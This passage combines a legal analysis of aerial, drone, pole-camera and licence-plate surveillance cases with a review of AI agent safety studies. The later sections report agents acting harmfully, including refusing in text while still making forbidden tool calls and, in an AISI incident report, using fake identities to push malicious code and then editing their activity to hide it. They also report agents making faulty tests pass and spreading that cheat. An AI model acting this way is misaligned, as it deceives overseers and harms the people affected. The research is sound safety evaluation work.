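The trial judge refused to stop the flights, and a panel of three appeal judges narrowly agreed with him. In June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit reversed that decision by eight votes to seven. Chief Judge Roger Gregory's majority opinion held that accessing the data was a search, because the data let police draw conclusions from the whole of a person's movements. As with the phone records in *Carpenter*, police could choose a suspect and then trace where he had been over the previous month. Gregory compared this to having fitted everyone in the city with an ankle monitor.

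The trial judge had stressed the gaps in the record. Gregory answered that the data in *Jones* and *Carpenter* had gaps too. Most people move around mostly by day, and many begin and end the day at home, so a record that stops at sunset still captures their habits.

The trial judge had also accused the activists of lumping several kinds of surveillance together and calling the total a search. Kerr makes a similar complaint about the mosaic theory, but Gregory's reply avoided much of it. He identified one act as the search, accessing the aerial data, and used the street cameras and plate readers only to show what that act could reveal. *Kyllo* supported him, because the police could not avoid the warrant requirement by pointing out how much interpretation the dots needed.

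On this view, the 1980s cases were not relevant because each concerned a separate operation against a particular target, while the Baltimore planes recorded everyone. Nobody objected to any single photograph, and Gregory called the "aerial" nature of the programme "only incidental". The police could still watch from a plane, but they needed a warrant to use a record of the whole population to reconstruct where people had been.

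The distinction applies fairly well to agents. The Lisbon agent's movement between companies is no more alarming than a human travel agent ringing each of them. A searchable archive of everyone whose details such agents had come across would be more alarming, and replacing the names with numbers would do little to protect those people. If the archive still showed a late arrival at a particular hotel on a particular night in May, someone could find the name in the hotel's guest register.

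### Short tracks and a thin record

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, began his Fourth Amendment argument with older cases that allowed the government to photograph half-inch objects at a chemical plant and look into a backyard from 1,000 feet. Given those rulings, he could not see how recording people as blurred dots on public streets violated anyone's privacy. The trial judge had found that the planes could follow a person for at most twelve hours, and the majority conceded that many tracks lasted a few hours or less. The cameras could not record indoors, and analysts could not tell whether the person leaving a building was the one who had entered it.

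Wilkinson also thought the programme had a different purpose from phone tracking. He said the police used phone records to investigate existing suspects, whereas the planes helped them find unknown people who had been near a violent crime. He compared this to the roadside checkpoints for drunk drivers that the Supreme Court had allowed in 1990. Baltimore had 335 murders in 2020, and he accused the majority of ignoring them. Blocking the planes might push cities towards systems like Chicago's, which has at least 35,000 cameras on the ground that can zoom in on small objects.

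The auditors' findings undercut the claim that tracking could not continue from one day to the next. They described an investigation in which the home of a suspect's mother was watched for two days, and a report that followed one vehicle over three days and listed eleven stops. The city said it had meant only that it could not produce an uninterrupted track, which is true but not very reassuring. However, the audit was outside the court record, and the majority said it did not rely on the audit. Wilkinson had a fair complaint, because the record ran to less than a hundred pages and a trial could have established how the police used the system.

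He was also right that the work was slow. An analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of someone's movements, whereas the police could get phone records almost effortlessly. But the slowness protects people only as long as the analyst is human. Software can take over the job of following a dot from one image to the next, and the same archive would then take much less work to search.

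The court split eight to seven, but only five of the seven dissenters joined the part of Wilkinson's opinion about the Fourth Amendment. Judge Albert Diaz called the constitutional question close and dissented because he thought there was nothing left to decide once the programme had ended. *Chatrie* has since weakened the argument that short tracks are not searches by holding that obtaining two hours of phone data was a search, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on a system like Baltimore's.

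### The silent helicopter

In his *Riley* dissent, Justice William Brennan imagined a helicopter that could hover above a patio without noise, wind or dust while the police observed what people were reading and who had come to dinner. He wrote that the reasoning of the four justices who relied on legal altitude would have allowed it. Police drones make some noise, but they are quiet enough to make his example practical. Kim's *Modern Drone Surveillance* describes a drone that can fly for up to 40 minutes and read a licence plate from 800 feet away.

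Courts have mostly avoided saying whether the 1980s cases cover drones. In Michigan, Long Lake Township used a drone to photograph the property of Todd and Heather Maxon, whom it accused of keeping too much junk there. A state appeals court held that this was a search. The Michigan Supreme Court decided the case in *Long Lake Tp. v. Maxon* (2024) without answering that question, and a comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, complains that the court "ducked" it. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the court relied on the exclusionary rule, under which courts can refuse to hear evidence from an unlawful search. The justices held that the rule did not apply to a civil dispute over zoning, so the township could use its pictures even if taking them was an unlawful search.

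The Alaska Supreme Court gave a clearer answer in *State of Alaska v. John William McKelvey III* (2024). State troopers had flown past McKelvey's wooded property near Fairbanks in a small plane at about 600 feet and photographed his greenhouse through a lens with roughly nine-times magnification. The state argued that small planes are everywhere in Alaska and that any passenger could have taken the same picture. The court rejected this argument and ruled that the troopers had needed a warrant. It based the decision on the state constitution, which explicitly protects privacy, so the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

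The Alaska court also avoided the problem with O'Connor's test. It criticised federal courts for treating reasonable expectations as a question of fact about what people commonly do, and asked instead how much privacy a free society should preserve. The frequency of private flights therefore did not count against McKelvey. This approach requires judges to make an open value judgement, which Gorsuch thinks they are badly placed to do. Leary's *State v. McKelvey* (2024) notes the court's concern that aerial zoom photography could have a "chilling effect" on Alaskans' sense of security. Two of the five justices would have gone further and required a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of a home, with or without a zoom lens. The ruling's practical effect may be small. A spokesman for the state's public safety department told the Juneau Empire that its drone programme had followed the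 same limits from the start.

Elsewhere, people who object to drones can struggle to get a ruling at all. Kim describes the case of Keni Mae Meyer, who was partly undressed on her land in Sonoma County, California, in 2020 when she looked up and saw a county drone hovering above her. The county was looking for building violations and eventually obtained a judgment against her for more than $375,000. She sued over the flights, but in July 2025 a federal judge dismissed her complaint because it lacked enough detail about how the programme had affected her. The details of each flight were largely in the county's records, which she could normally have demanded only if her case had survived that stage. Someone harmed by an agent could face the same difficulty if only the company that runs it has the log.

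### A drone for every emergency call

Some states have acted without waiting for the federal courts. The digital rights group EFF (2024) reports that at least half a dozen, including Florida and Virginia, require a warrant for police drone use, with exceptions. The number of drones is growing quickly. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a drone takes off from a rooftop dock when someone calls the emergency services and often arrives before any officer. Software does much of the flying, so an operator at a desk across the city can supervise several drones at once.

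Such flights need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, which simplified its procedure in spring 2025. EFF found that more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had waivers by February 2026, and that the administration had issued more waivers in ten months than in the previous seven years. Not every agency with a waiver has started a programme, but some programmes are large. Kim reports that the Las Vegas police flew more than 10,000 drone missions in 2025.

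A single flight to a car crash is much closer to *Riley* than to Baltimore, since it responds to one event and does not record the whole city. Ten thousand flights a year are harder to classify if the police keep the footage. The footage would have many gaps, but it could show faces and number plates, while the Baltimore planes' pictures showed dots. Gregory's reasoning would probably apply to such an archive if the police could use it to reconstruct people's routines, though no court has said how much footage that would take. Other equipment could fill some of the gaps. Flock Safety, which sells both licence plate readers and drones, has begun adding plate-reading software to its drones, which can send what they record to the same databases as its roadside cameras.

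## Fixed cameras and Norfolk's licence plate readers

A camera on a utility pole can record one place for months, but it cannot track people once they leave its view. Federal appeals courts have relied on that limit to let police film homes and businesses without a warrant. Police now also link hundreds of roadside cameras to a shared database, so a car that leaves one camera's view may soon enter another's. In January 2026, a federal judge in Norfolk, Virginia, had to decide whether such a network was still just a set of fixed cameras or had become a way of tracking people.

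### Eighteen months outside one house

When police in Illinois suspected Travis Tuggle of trafficking drugs, they put three cameras on utility poles near his home. Dorf on Law's *Telephone Pole Cameras and Long-Term Government Surveillance* (2021) reports that the cameras recorded day and night, worked in the dark and could zoom, pan and tilt. At least one stayed up for eighteen months. Agents often watched live and could review the stored footage.

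In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that this was not a search. The court reasoned that taking a one-second picture of the front of a house is not a search, because any passer-by can see the same thing, and that eighteen months of recording did not change the answer. Kerr's sequential approach works in much the same way. It spares judges from deciding how many months are too many, which the *Tuggle* court called an obvious problem.

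The judges still warned that the *Katz* test had created a "perilous circularity" for new technology, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Seventh Circuit Again Says Long-Term Pole Camera Surveillance Isn’t Unconstitutional* (2024). O'Connor's test for aircraft has the same weakness, since it protects less privacy as the technology becomes more common.

In 2024 the Seventh Circuit upheld thirteen months of filming outside the home of Charles House. According to Midpage's *United States v. Charles House*, the footage helped establish patterns connecting House to packages of drugs. A passer-by could have seen him on any day but would not have noticed a pattern that took months to emerge. One judge accepted that *Tuggle* decided the case but, the Defender Services Office (2024) reports, would have called the filming a search if there had been no precedent.

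The First Circuit split evenly on the question in *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), but the supreme courts of Colorado and South Dakota have held that police need a warrant to point a camera at a home for months. According to Reason (2025), both courts were concerned about the accumulated record of when residents and guests came and went. A federal judge in Iowa said that continuous warrantless filming of a home was on "tenuous constitutional grounds".

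A fence can change the result even in federal court. Midpage's *United States v. Travis Tuggle* (2021) lists a 1987 decision in which the Fifth Circuit found that using a pole camera was a search because it gave a view over a fence into a backyard that people could not otherwise see. This is hard to reconcile with *Ciraolo*, decided a year earlier, in which the Supreme Court allowed police to look over a ten-foot fence from a plane.

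Police suspected Eric Kendrick of running a cocaine business from a repair shop in Indianapolis and filmed the shop for about two weeks from a pole across the street. They then obtained search warrants and found 55 kilograms of cocaine. The shop had a fence too, a six-foot wooden one, but Police1's *Pole cameras, privacy and the view from the street* reports that officers on the street could see many of the same activities through its 30-foot opening. The Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Kendrick* (2026) that the filming was not a search. The court considered the camera's zoom unimportant because the public can buy similar equipment, and it noted that a business receives less protection than a home. The decision came in July, the month after *Chatrie*, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Seventh Circuit Update Part 1* (2026), so at least one appeals court still treats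 a single camera much as it did before.

### A buoy and a reef

*United States v. Green*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, gives the fullest explanation of how a fixed camera differs from a tracking device. Police had filmed the back of a house for two days, and the footage showed Demetrius Green stepping outside twice. *D.C.Cir.: Pole camera not governed by mosaic theory* reproduces the court's reasoning.

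The court admitted that a pole camera is not quite like an agent sitting on top of the pole with binoculars, because an agent's attention lapses and the camera can record everything in front of it for years. But the court saw a material difference between pole camera footage and phone or GPS records. Location tracking covers all the places a person goes but reveals little about what he does there. A fixed camera records one place in more depth. It may show when someone comes and goes, who visits him and how often he mows the lawn, but it shows nothing about him once he leaves the frame.

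The judges compared location data to a buoy that drifts across the ocean and reports whatever it touches. They compared a pole camera to a buoy anchored to a reef, which may provide complete information about that reef but little about the rest of the sea. They added that police who put up a camera because they suspect someone cannot use it to see what happened before it was installed, whereas phone records do let them look back.

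The distinction describes the technology well but is less persuasive as a measure of privacy, because a camera aimed at somebody's front door can record their routine and visitors without following them anywhere. The Colorado and South Dakota courts were protecting that information.

*Chatrie* has also weakened one part of the reasoning in *Green*. The *Green* court stressed how little the two days of footage had revealed, but Kagan has since written that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it finds. The main argument still holds, because police know before they switch on a camera that it cannot see around the corner.

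The same contrast applies to records of what an agent does. An airline's log of the Lisbon booking is narrow and deep. It could show every fare the agent compared and every page it opened on the airline's site, but nothing it did elsewhere.

The court left open whether pole cameras would amount to a search if police used them for longer, used more of them, or combined them with facial recognition, automated tracking or artificial intelligence to build a far fuller picture of someone's life. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sands and Runkle (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether even the two days of filming were a search.

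### What Norfolk's cameras recorded

Norfolk's licence plate readers come close to the situation that the *Green* court left undecided, although they identify cars, not faces. The *Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* describes 176 cameras from Flock Safety that photograph nearly every car passing in one direction, day and night. AI software reads the plate and records the car's make, type, colour and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. Officers can search for a plate or a description, or list every car that passed a particular camera. They can also put a car on a "hotlist" and receive an alert when a camera detects it.

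The cameras stand in only about 75 clusters, because police placed as many as four at a single junction to cover every direction. Norfolk covers 66 square miles and has about 1,700 miles of road. The police can also use data from 43 Flock cameras that other owners operate in the city. The system generally keeps data for 21 days, though officers can download material and keep it longer.

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city in 2024. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times, or about 3.5 and 2.4 times a day. The plaintiffs thought these totals were too low because they left out partial plate readings, while the city thought they were too high because the same camera sometimes photographed a car twice within seconds. Judge Mark Davis used a figure of two to three a day and noted that both plaintiffs'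 main cars were among the 5 per cent that the system recorded most often.

Phone tracking records locations much more often than Norfolk's cameras do. The phone company in *Carpenter* logged a position 101 times a day, about 29 times as often as Norfolk recorded Schmidt's car and 42 times as often as it recorded Arrington's. The Google service in *Chatrie* logged positions more than 200 times as often as Norfolk recorded Schmidt's car. On days when the cameras recorded a plaintiff's car more than once, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart.

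These averages somewhat understate what the cameras can reveal. A cell tower placed Carpenter within an area of up to four square miles, whereas a plate reader shows which junction a car passed. Over 21 days, the database would collect about 73 sightings of Schmidt's car, slightly more than the roughly 60 readings from the two hours at issue in *Chatrie*. The Google readings are much better for reconstructing one journey, but three weeks of scattered sightings might well be more useful for learning Schmidt's weekly routine.

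### A sheet of paper with 75 holes

The city argued that photographing cars on public streets cannot invade anyone's privacy. It said that tracking begins only when an officer searches the database, and that the police had never searched for either plaintiff. It added that even if they had, 75 groups of cameras could not show the whole of a person's movements.

The plaintiffs objected to the camera network and its database, not to any single photograph. They said police could combine the database with other information to work out where people live, work and worship. On appeal, *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) bases this argument on three concerns from *Carpenter*: the records allow deductions about people's habits, they are cheap and easy to collect compared with human surveillance, and they let police reconstruct the past. The brief also compares Norfolk's cameras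 to the Baltimore planes. The Institute for Justice, which represents the plaintiffs, reports in *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk’s License Plate Reader* (2026) that Norfolk's police chief said it would be difficult to drive any distance without passing a camera.

Davis ruled for the city without deciding whether collecting photographs that nobody looks up could ever be a search. He asked what the database could reveal if an officer did search it, and concluded that it would reveal far less than the aerial images. To illustrate this, he imagined covering each Baltimore photograph with a black sheet of paper that had 75 holes in it. The cameras did not consistently show where a trip began, where it ended or where the driver stopped on the way. The plaintiffs' experts could estimate the route a car had probably taken, but Davis thought this was very different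 from a record of its actual route.

He also rejected what he called the plaintiffs' jigsaw theory, that a search occurs whenever plate data help police to piece together someone's movements. He reasoned that the more work police must do to fill the gaps, the less the cameras themselves record. Analysts in Baltimore had the route and needed other sources mainly to learn whose it was, whereas police in Norfolk have a plate that does much to identify the driver but need other sources for most of the route. This is a fair reading of the Baltimore decision, in which the court considered what the aerial data themselves made possible.

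Davis was less convincing about sensitive places. He accepted that a well-placed camera could connect a car to one church or one business, but he thought the constitutional problem lay in collecting all such facts about a person, not just one. That view is hard to reconcile with Kagan's later point in *Chatrie* that a single trip can be very private.

Davis treated a Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 as some evidence of what the public finds reasonable, but he insisted that legislators could not settle the constitutional question by themselves. The law cut the retention period from 30 days to 21 and stopped Norfolk from sharing its data with police outside the state. It also requires audits and lets officers search the data only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or investigating a crime that they reasonably suspect has occurred.

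He also did not approve every future network. He answered the question of when plate readers become too intrusive with "not today". In a footnote, he considered a city with cameras on several corners in a row and said the outcome there might follow the separate opinions in *Jones* on long-term GPS tracking.

### The appeal and the split over plate readers

The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had decided the Baltimore case, and filed their opening brief in April 2026. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) supported them, arguing that the technology's reach makes the programme a search. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* two months after the plaintiffs filed their brief. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) observes that the appeal judges will therefore have guidance that Davis did not. Smalley's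 *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (2026) reports that the appeal was still pending in early October.

The plaintiffs lost because Davis looked for something close to a complete record of their movements and didn't find one. *Chatrie* helps them on that point, because the Supreme Court found a search in two hours of data. They could still lose, because Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly on the ground that the suspect in *Knotts* had stayed on public roads, and Norfolk's cameras record only public roads.

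The plaintiffs' case is also weaker because nobody looked up their records. In both *Chatrie* and the Baltimore case, the search occurred when police gained access to the records. Davis held that Schmidt and Arrington could challenge only the collection and storage of theirs. A driver whose records an officer has looked up is in a stronger position.

In May 2026 a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed the California plates on Melisa Kyle's car and looked them up in Flock's national database, which returned more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. He stopped her, questioned her about her travels and found methamphetamine in the car. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) reports that he had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search. On 1 October Judge Sara Hill excluded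 the evidence, relying heavily on *Chatrie*. She acknowledged that plate reader data is less detailed than phone records but objected that police could passively catalogue everyone's whereabouts and use the results whenever convenient.

In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected her reasoning. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis thought the database provided only snapshots of a car on a public road and refused to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later. Most earlier rulings are consistent with his. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) treats the recent cases as a sign that plate readers are unconstitutional, but it was written two weeks before the Alabama decision, and its title now looks premature.

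An earlier Cleveland case, decided in *Opinion and Order* (Calabrese, 2025), involved a robbery investigation that started without a plate number. An analyst searched two networks of plate readers for a black Chevrolet with a temporary tag and a bumper sticker. One photograph showed the plate number, which led to Lawrence Sturdivant. The judge called the constitutional issue close and difficult and said that getting a warrant would have been the best practice, but let prosecutors use the evidence.

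The frequency of the records cannot explain why these cases came out differently.

| Record | Readings per day | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Google location records in *Chatrie* | About 720 | Search |
| Cell tower records in *Carpenter* | 101 | Search |
| Schmidt's car in Norfolk | 3.5 | No search |
| Arrington's car in Norfolk | 2.4 | No search |
| Kyle's car in several states | At least 1.7 | Search |
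| Sturdivant's car around Cleveland | 0.6 | No search |

The last figure includes only the 26 photographs in the court record, so the cameras may have recorded Sturdivant's car more often. But Kyle won even though Flock's cameras photographed her car about half as often as Schmidt's. Her records covered a much larger area, and an officer had used them against her.

### How many cameras make a track

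Kerr doubts that courts can find a stable middle position. In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), he argues that judges have two coherent choices, which are to hold that searching plate reader data is always a Fourth Amendment search or that it never is on public roads. If the answer depended on the number of cameras in a town, police would install just fewer than the limit. Kerr also thinks a rule against combining data from different cameras would be hard to apply.

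The Cleveland case supports his objection to counting cameras. The surrounding county had 1,636 Flock cameras, about nine times as many as Norfolk, yet the court record contained far fewer pictures of Sturdivant's car than Norfolk collected of either plaintiff's car. It is also unclear whose cameras a court should count. Davis considered Norfolk's 176, but the deputy in Tulsa could search a national network. Sanders describes how Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras in 2025 for a woman who they said had induced her own abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her life.

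Coverage also varies by neighbourhood. *Brief of Amici Curiae the Innocence Project* (Wasserman, 2026) cites a statistical analysis which found that Norfolk's cameras are concentrated in majority-Black areas. A citywide average is a poor measure of surveillance for someone who cannot leave home without passing a camera.

But both of Kerr's choices have drawbacks. If every lookup is a search, police would normally need a warrant to check whether a camera saw a stolen car ten minutes ago. A city could put a camera on every corner and keep the results for years if no lookup is a search. Davis's approach at least accounts for the differences between these systems, although a police department would have trouble telling when its network has grown too large.

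His footnote also shows the limits of the distinction in *Green*. A single camera covers only one place, but a thousand linked cameras could follow a car across a city almost as well as a GPS device, while also recording what the car looked like at each point. The contrast between fixed and moving surveillance is therefore partly a matter of coverage. The remaining difference is that a phone goes into the clinic with its owner, while the car stays outside.

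Matching sightings from different cameras also requires an identifier that every camera can read. In Norfolk this is the licence plate, which the law requires drivers to display, so the software can connect two sightings of a car even when they are miles and hours apart. Baltimore's analysts had no such identifier, and companies that deal with an AI agent may be in a worse position still. Suppose the airline, the hotel and the payment company in the Lisbon example each keep a perfect log, but the logs show only that the traveller logged in or paid. Adding a fourth company's log would not reveal which of those actions the agent took.

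## Testing the same model with and without tools

If an airline cannot tell which actions in a customer's account were taken by an agent, it has to rely on the developer to have tested the agent properly before release. But a chat test of whether a model refuses harmful requests is useful here only if the model also refuses them when it has a browser or an email account. Since 2024, researchers have checked this by giving the same model similar harmful requests with and without tools. Models usually refuse less often with tools, though the size of the drop varies widely.

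### A chat window and a browser

In 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues made one of the early comparisons, published as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025). They wrote 100 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a web browser and paired each with a chat request that had the same aim. For instance, the chat request might ask for a deceptive email, and the browser task would ask the agent to write it to a particular person.

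The harm lay in the text in 47 of the tasks and in the agent's actions in the other 53, such as guessing repeatedly at somebody's password. Each click in a task like that is usually harmless, so the researchers often had to judge the whole series of actions. They built 40 imitation websites so that the agents would not harm anyone. When a task needed the real internet, the researchers watched the agent as it worked.

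The researchers gave the requests to eight models without trying to trick them. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the harmful requests in chat and 74 per cent as a browser agent. The agent built on GPT-4-turbo attempted 67 per cent, while those built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10 per cent. In some runs the agent wrote that it could not help and then carried on with the task. These figures include failed attempts. GPT-4o did the grading and made some mistakes, both overcounting and undercounting attempts.

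*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on longer tasks. The researchers wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and expanded them to 440 by leaving out details or adding hints. Each task needed two to eight simulated tools, usually in a particular order. When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85 per cent of the tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro 78 per cent, GPT-4o 49 per cent and Mistral Large 2 only 1 per cent.

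They also wrote chat versions of some of the tasks for four of the models. GPT-4o refused 73 per cent of these, compared with 50 per cent of the matching agent tasks. Three Claude models refused about seven percentage points more often in chat. This difference amounts to only a handful of tasks, so some of it may be due to chance, although all three models differed in the same direction.

GPT-4o therefore had a gap of 62 points in one study and 23 in the other. One study counted attempts and the other refusals, but that probably does not explain all of the difference. The gap seems to depend on the tasks and the surrounding software as well as on the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites another figure from this period, from *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The web agent in that study failed to refuse 46.6 per cent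 of malicious tasks, while the same model without the agent software refused them all.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave AgentHarm's requests to eight models that anyone can download. They changed only the instructions and tools around each request.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible but told to reply in text | Refused when told to use the tools |
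|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 100% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Seven of the eight models refused at least about 90 per cent of chat requests, so a developer who tested them only in chat would have thought them similar. With tools, their refusal rates ranged from 10 to 79 per cent. Gemma 4, released in 2026, did much better than the smaller Llama 3.1 model from 2024. But the larger Llama 3.1 model's refusal rate fell by about as many points as the larger Gemma 4's, so age explains only part of the difference.

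Refusals fell in all eight models when the researchers listed the tools, even though the instructions still asked for a reply in words. This conflicts with the 2024 browser study, in which models also given dummy tools refused about as often as before. Kumar and colleagues, who ran that study, suspected that refusal training relies on short conversations and rarely includes the long web pages and action histories that agents have to process.

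Rodríguez and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. From these, they could detect that a request was harmful whether or not the model had tools. With tools, however, the signal had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. The models with tools apparently still recognised harmful requests but were less likely to refuse them.

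For someone who has only chat tests, the most useful figure is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe action once the model has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five downloadable models, using 384 sets of matched harmful requests. The share ranged from 10 per cent for Command R 7B to 52 per cent for Qwen3 14B. Command R's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests and every one of those uses was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the model's standing instructions cut the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 25 to 3 per cent, but the rate for Qwen3 14B was still 39 per cent.

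A model can also refuse a request in its text while attempting the forbidden action with a tool. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 wrote 266 refusals, and in 211 of those cases (79 per cent) it also attempted a forbidden tool call. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 per cent. A check of the text output would have found nothing wrong with those 211 GPT-5.2 answers, since each was a refusal that contained no private data.

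These numbers probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Most of the requests used known techniques for bypassing safety training, and in most of the fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if the model then went no further. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same behaviour when downloadable models were given harmful requests that used no such techniques. In a third of the harmful tool calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

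Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but they leaked less personal information. Controls on the tools can therefore reduce leaks even when the model keeps attempting forbidden calls.

The best recent results come from *SEAM* (2026), a November test of agents that operate a computer through its screen. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 took the harmful action in none of its runs and GPT-6.1-sol in 3.6 per cent. *SEAM*'s figures do not include a chat comparison, but with rates this low, the gap between agent and chat behaviour on these tasks cannot be more than a few points. That gap has probably narrowed a good deal since GPT-4o for the leading commercial models.

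However, Opus 5.5 also stopped and named a risk in 16 per cent of the harmless versions of the tasks, so it gave up some usefulness for safety. At high effort, GPT-6.1-sol's harmful rate fell to 0.2 per cent, but it left 95 per cent of those runs unfinished. The software around a model may matter too. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that agent frameworks, the programs that turn a model into an agent, generally went ahead with about 95 per cent or more of harmful tasks, however well the developer had trained the underlying model. This measure is harsh, since one attempt in three runs was enough to count. Still, a company that builds an agent on a well-behaved model should not assume that the agent will behave as well.

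### Nineteen actions on the open internet

In most of these studies, the user asks for something harmful, and a good agent refuses. An agent can also do harm by choosing harmful means to complete a legitimate task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026 and disclosed it in August.

The *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which AISI tested seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security problem such as finding a protected piece of data. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). The remaining five models took none in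 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters.

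He is right that these conditions made the behaviour possible, and 21 per cent is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary customers. But the conditions don't fully explain the deception. AISI reports that some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, points out that these agents had not broken out of a test environment, unlike the one in the Hugging Face intrusion that July.

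A refusal test would not have predicted any of this, because nobody asked the agents to deceive a maintainer. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because its general security monitoring flagged traffic going through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

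### One accepted cheat

One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used this material, so one agent's actions changed the test conditions for others, even though the runs were supposed to be separate.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for checking its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to tailor its code to the tests and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent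 cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

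Some of that difference may come from the problems rather than the teammates' influence, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt the others. A later experiment avoids this by controlling how many accepted cheats the file contained. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. The 44 per cent rate is probably so high because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

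Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better if they came early. Among warned agents, 20 per cent cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the check had already accepted it.

Testing agents one at a time would miss all of this, because the cause lies in the shared file, which a lone agent doesn't have. The model and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout. By repeating the solo test thousands of times, a tester could measure the 7 per cent more precisely but would learn nothing about the 94 per cent. Testing each agent in a network of 256 separately would have the same problem. In Vaid's networks of that size, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared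 with 2 per cent of the others. One agent's trajectory might show that it opened the file and copied what it found, but an investigator would need the other agents' records to learn where the cheat started and how far it spread.

The experiments do not show how common this is in practice. About 80 per cent of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Behaviour also varied widely between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The habit only sometimes carried over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty file. But when the large networks moved on to a second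 problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

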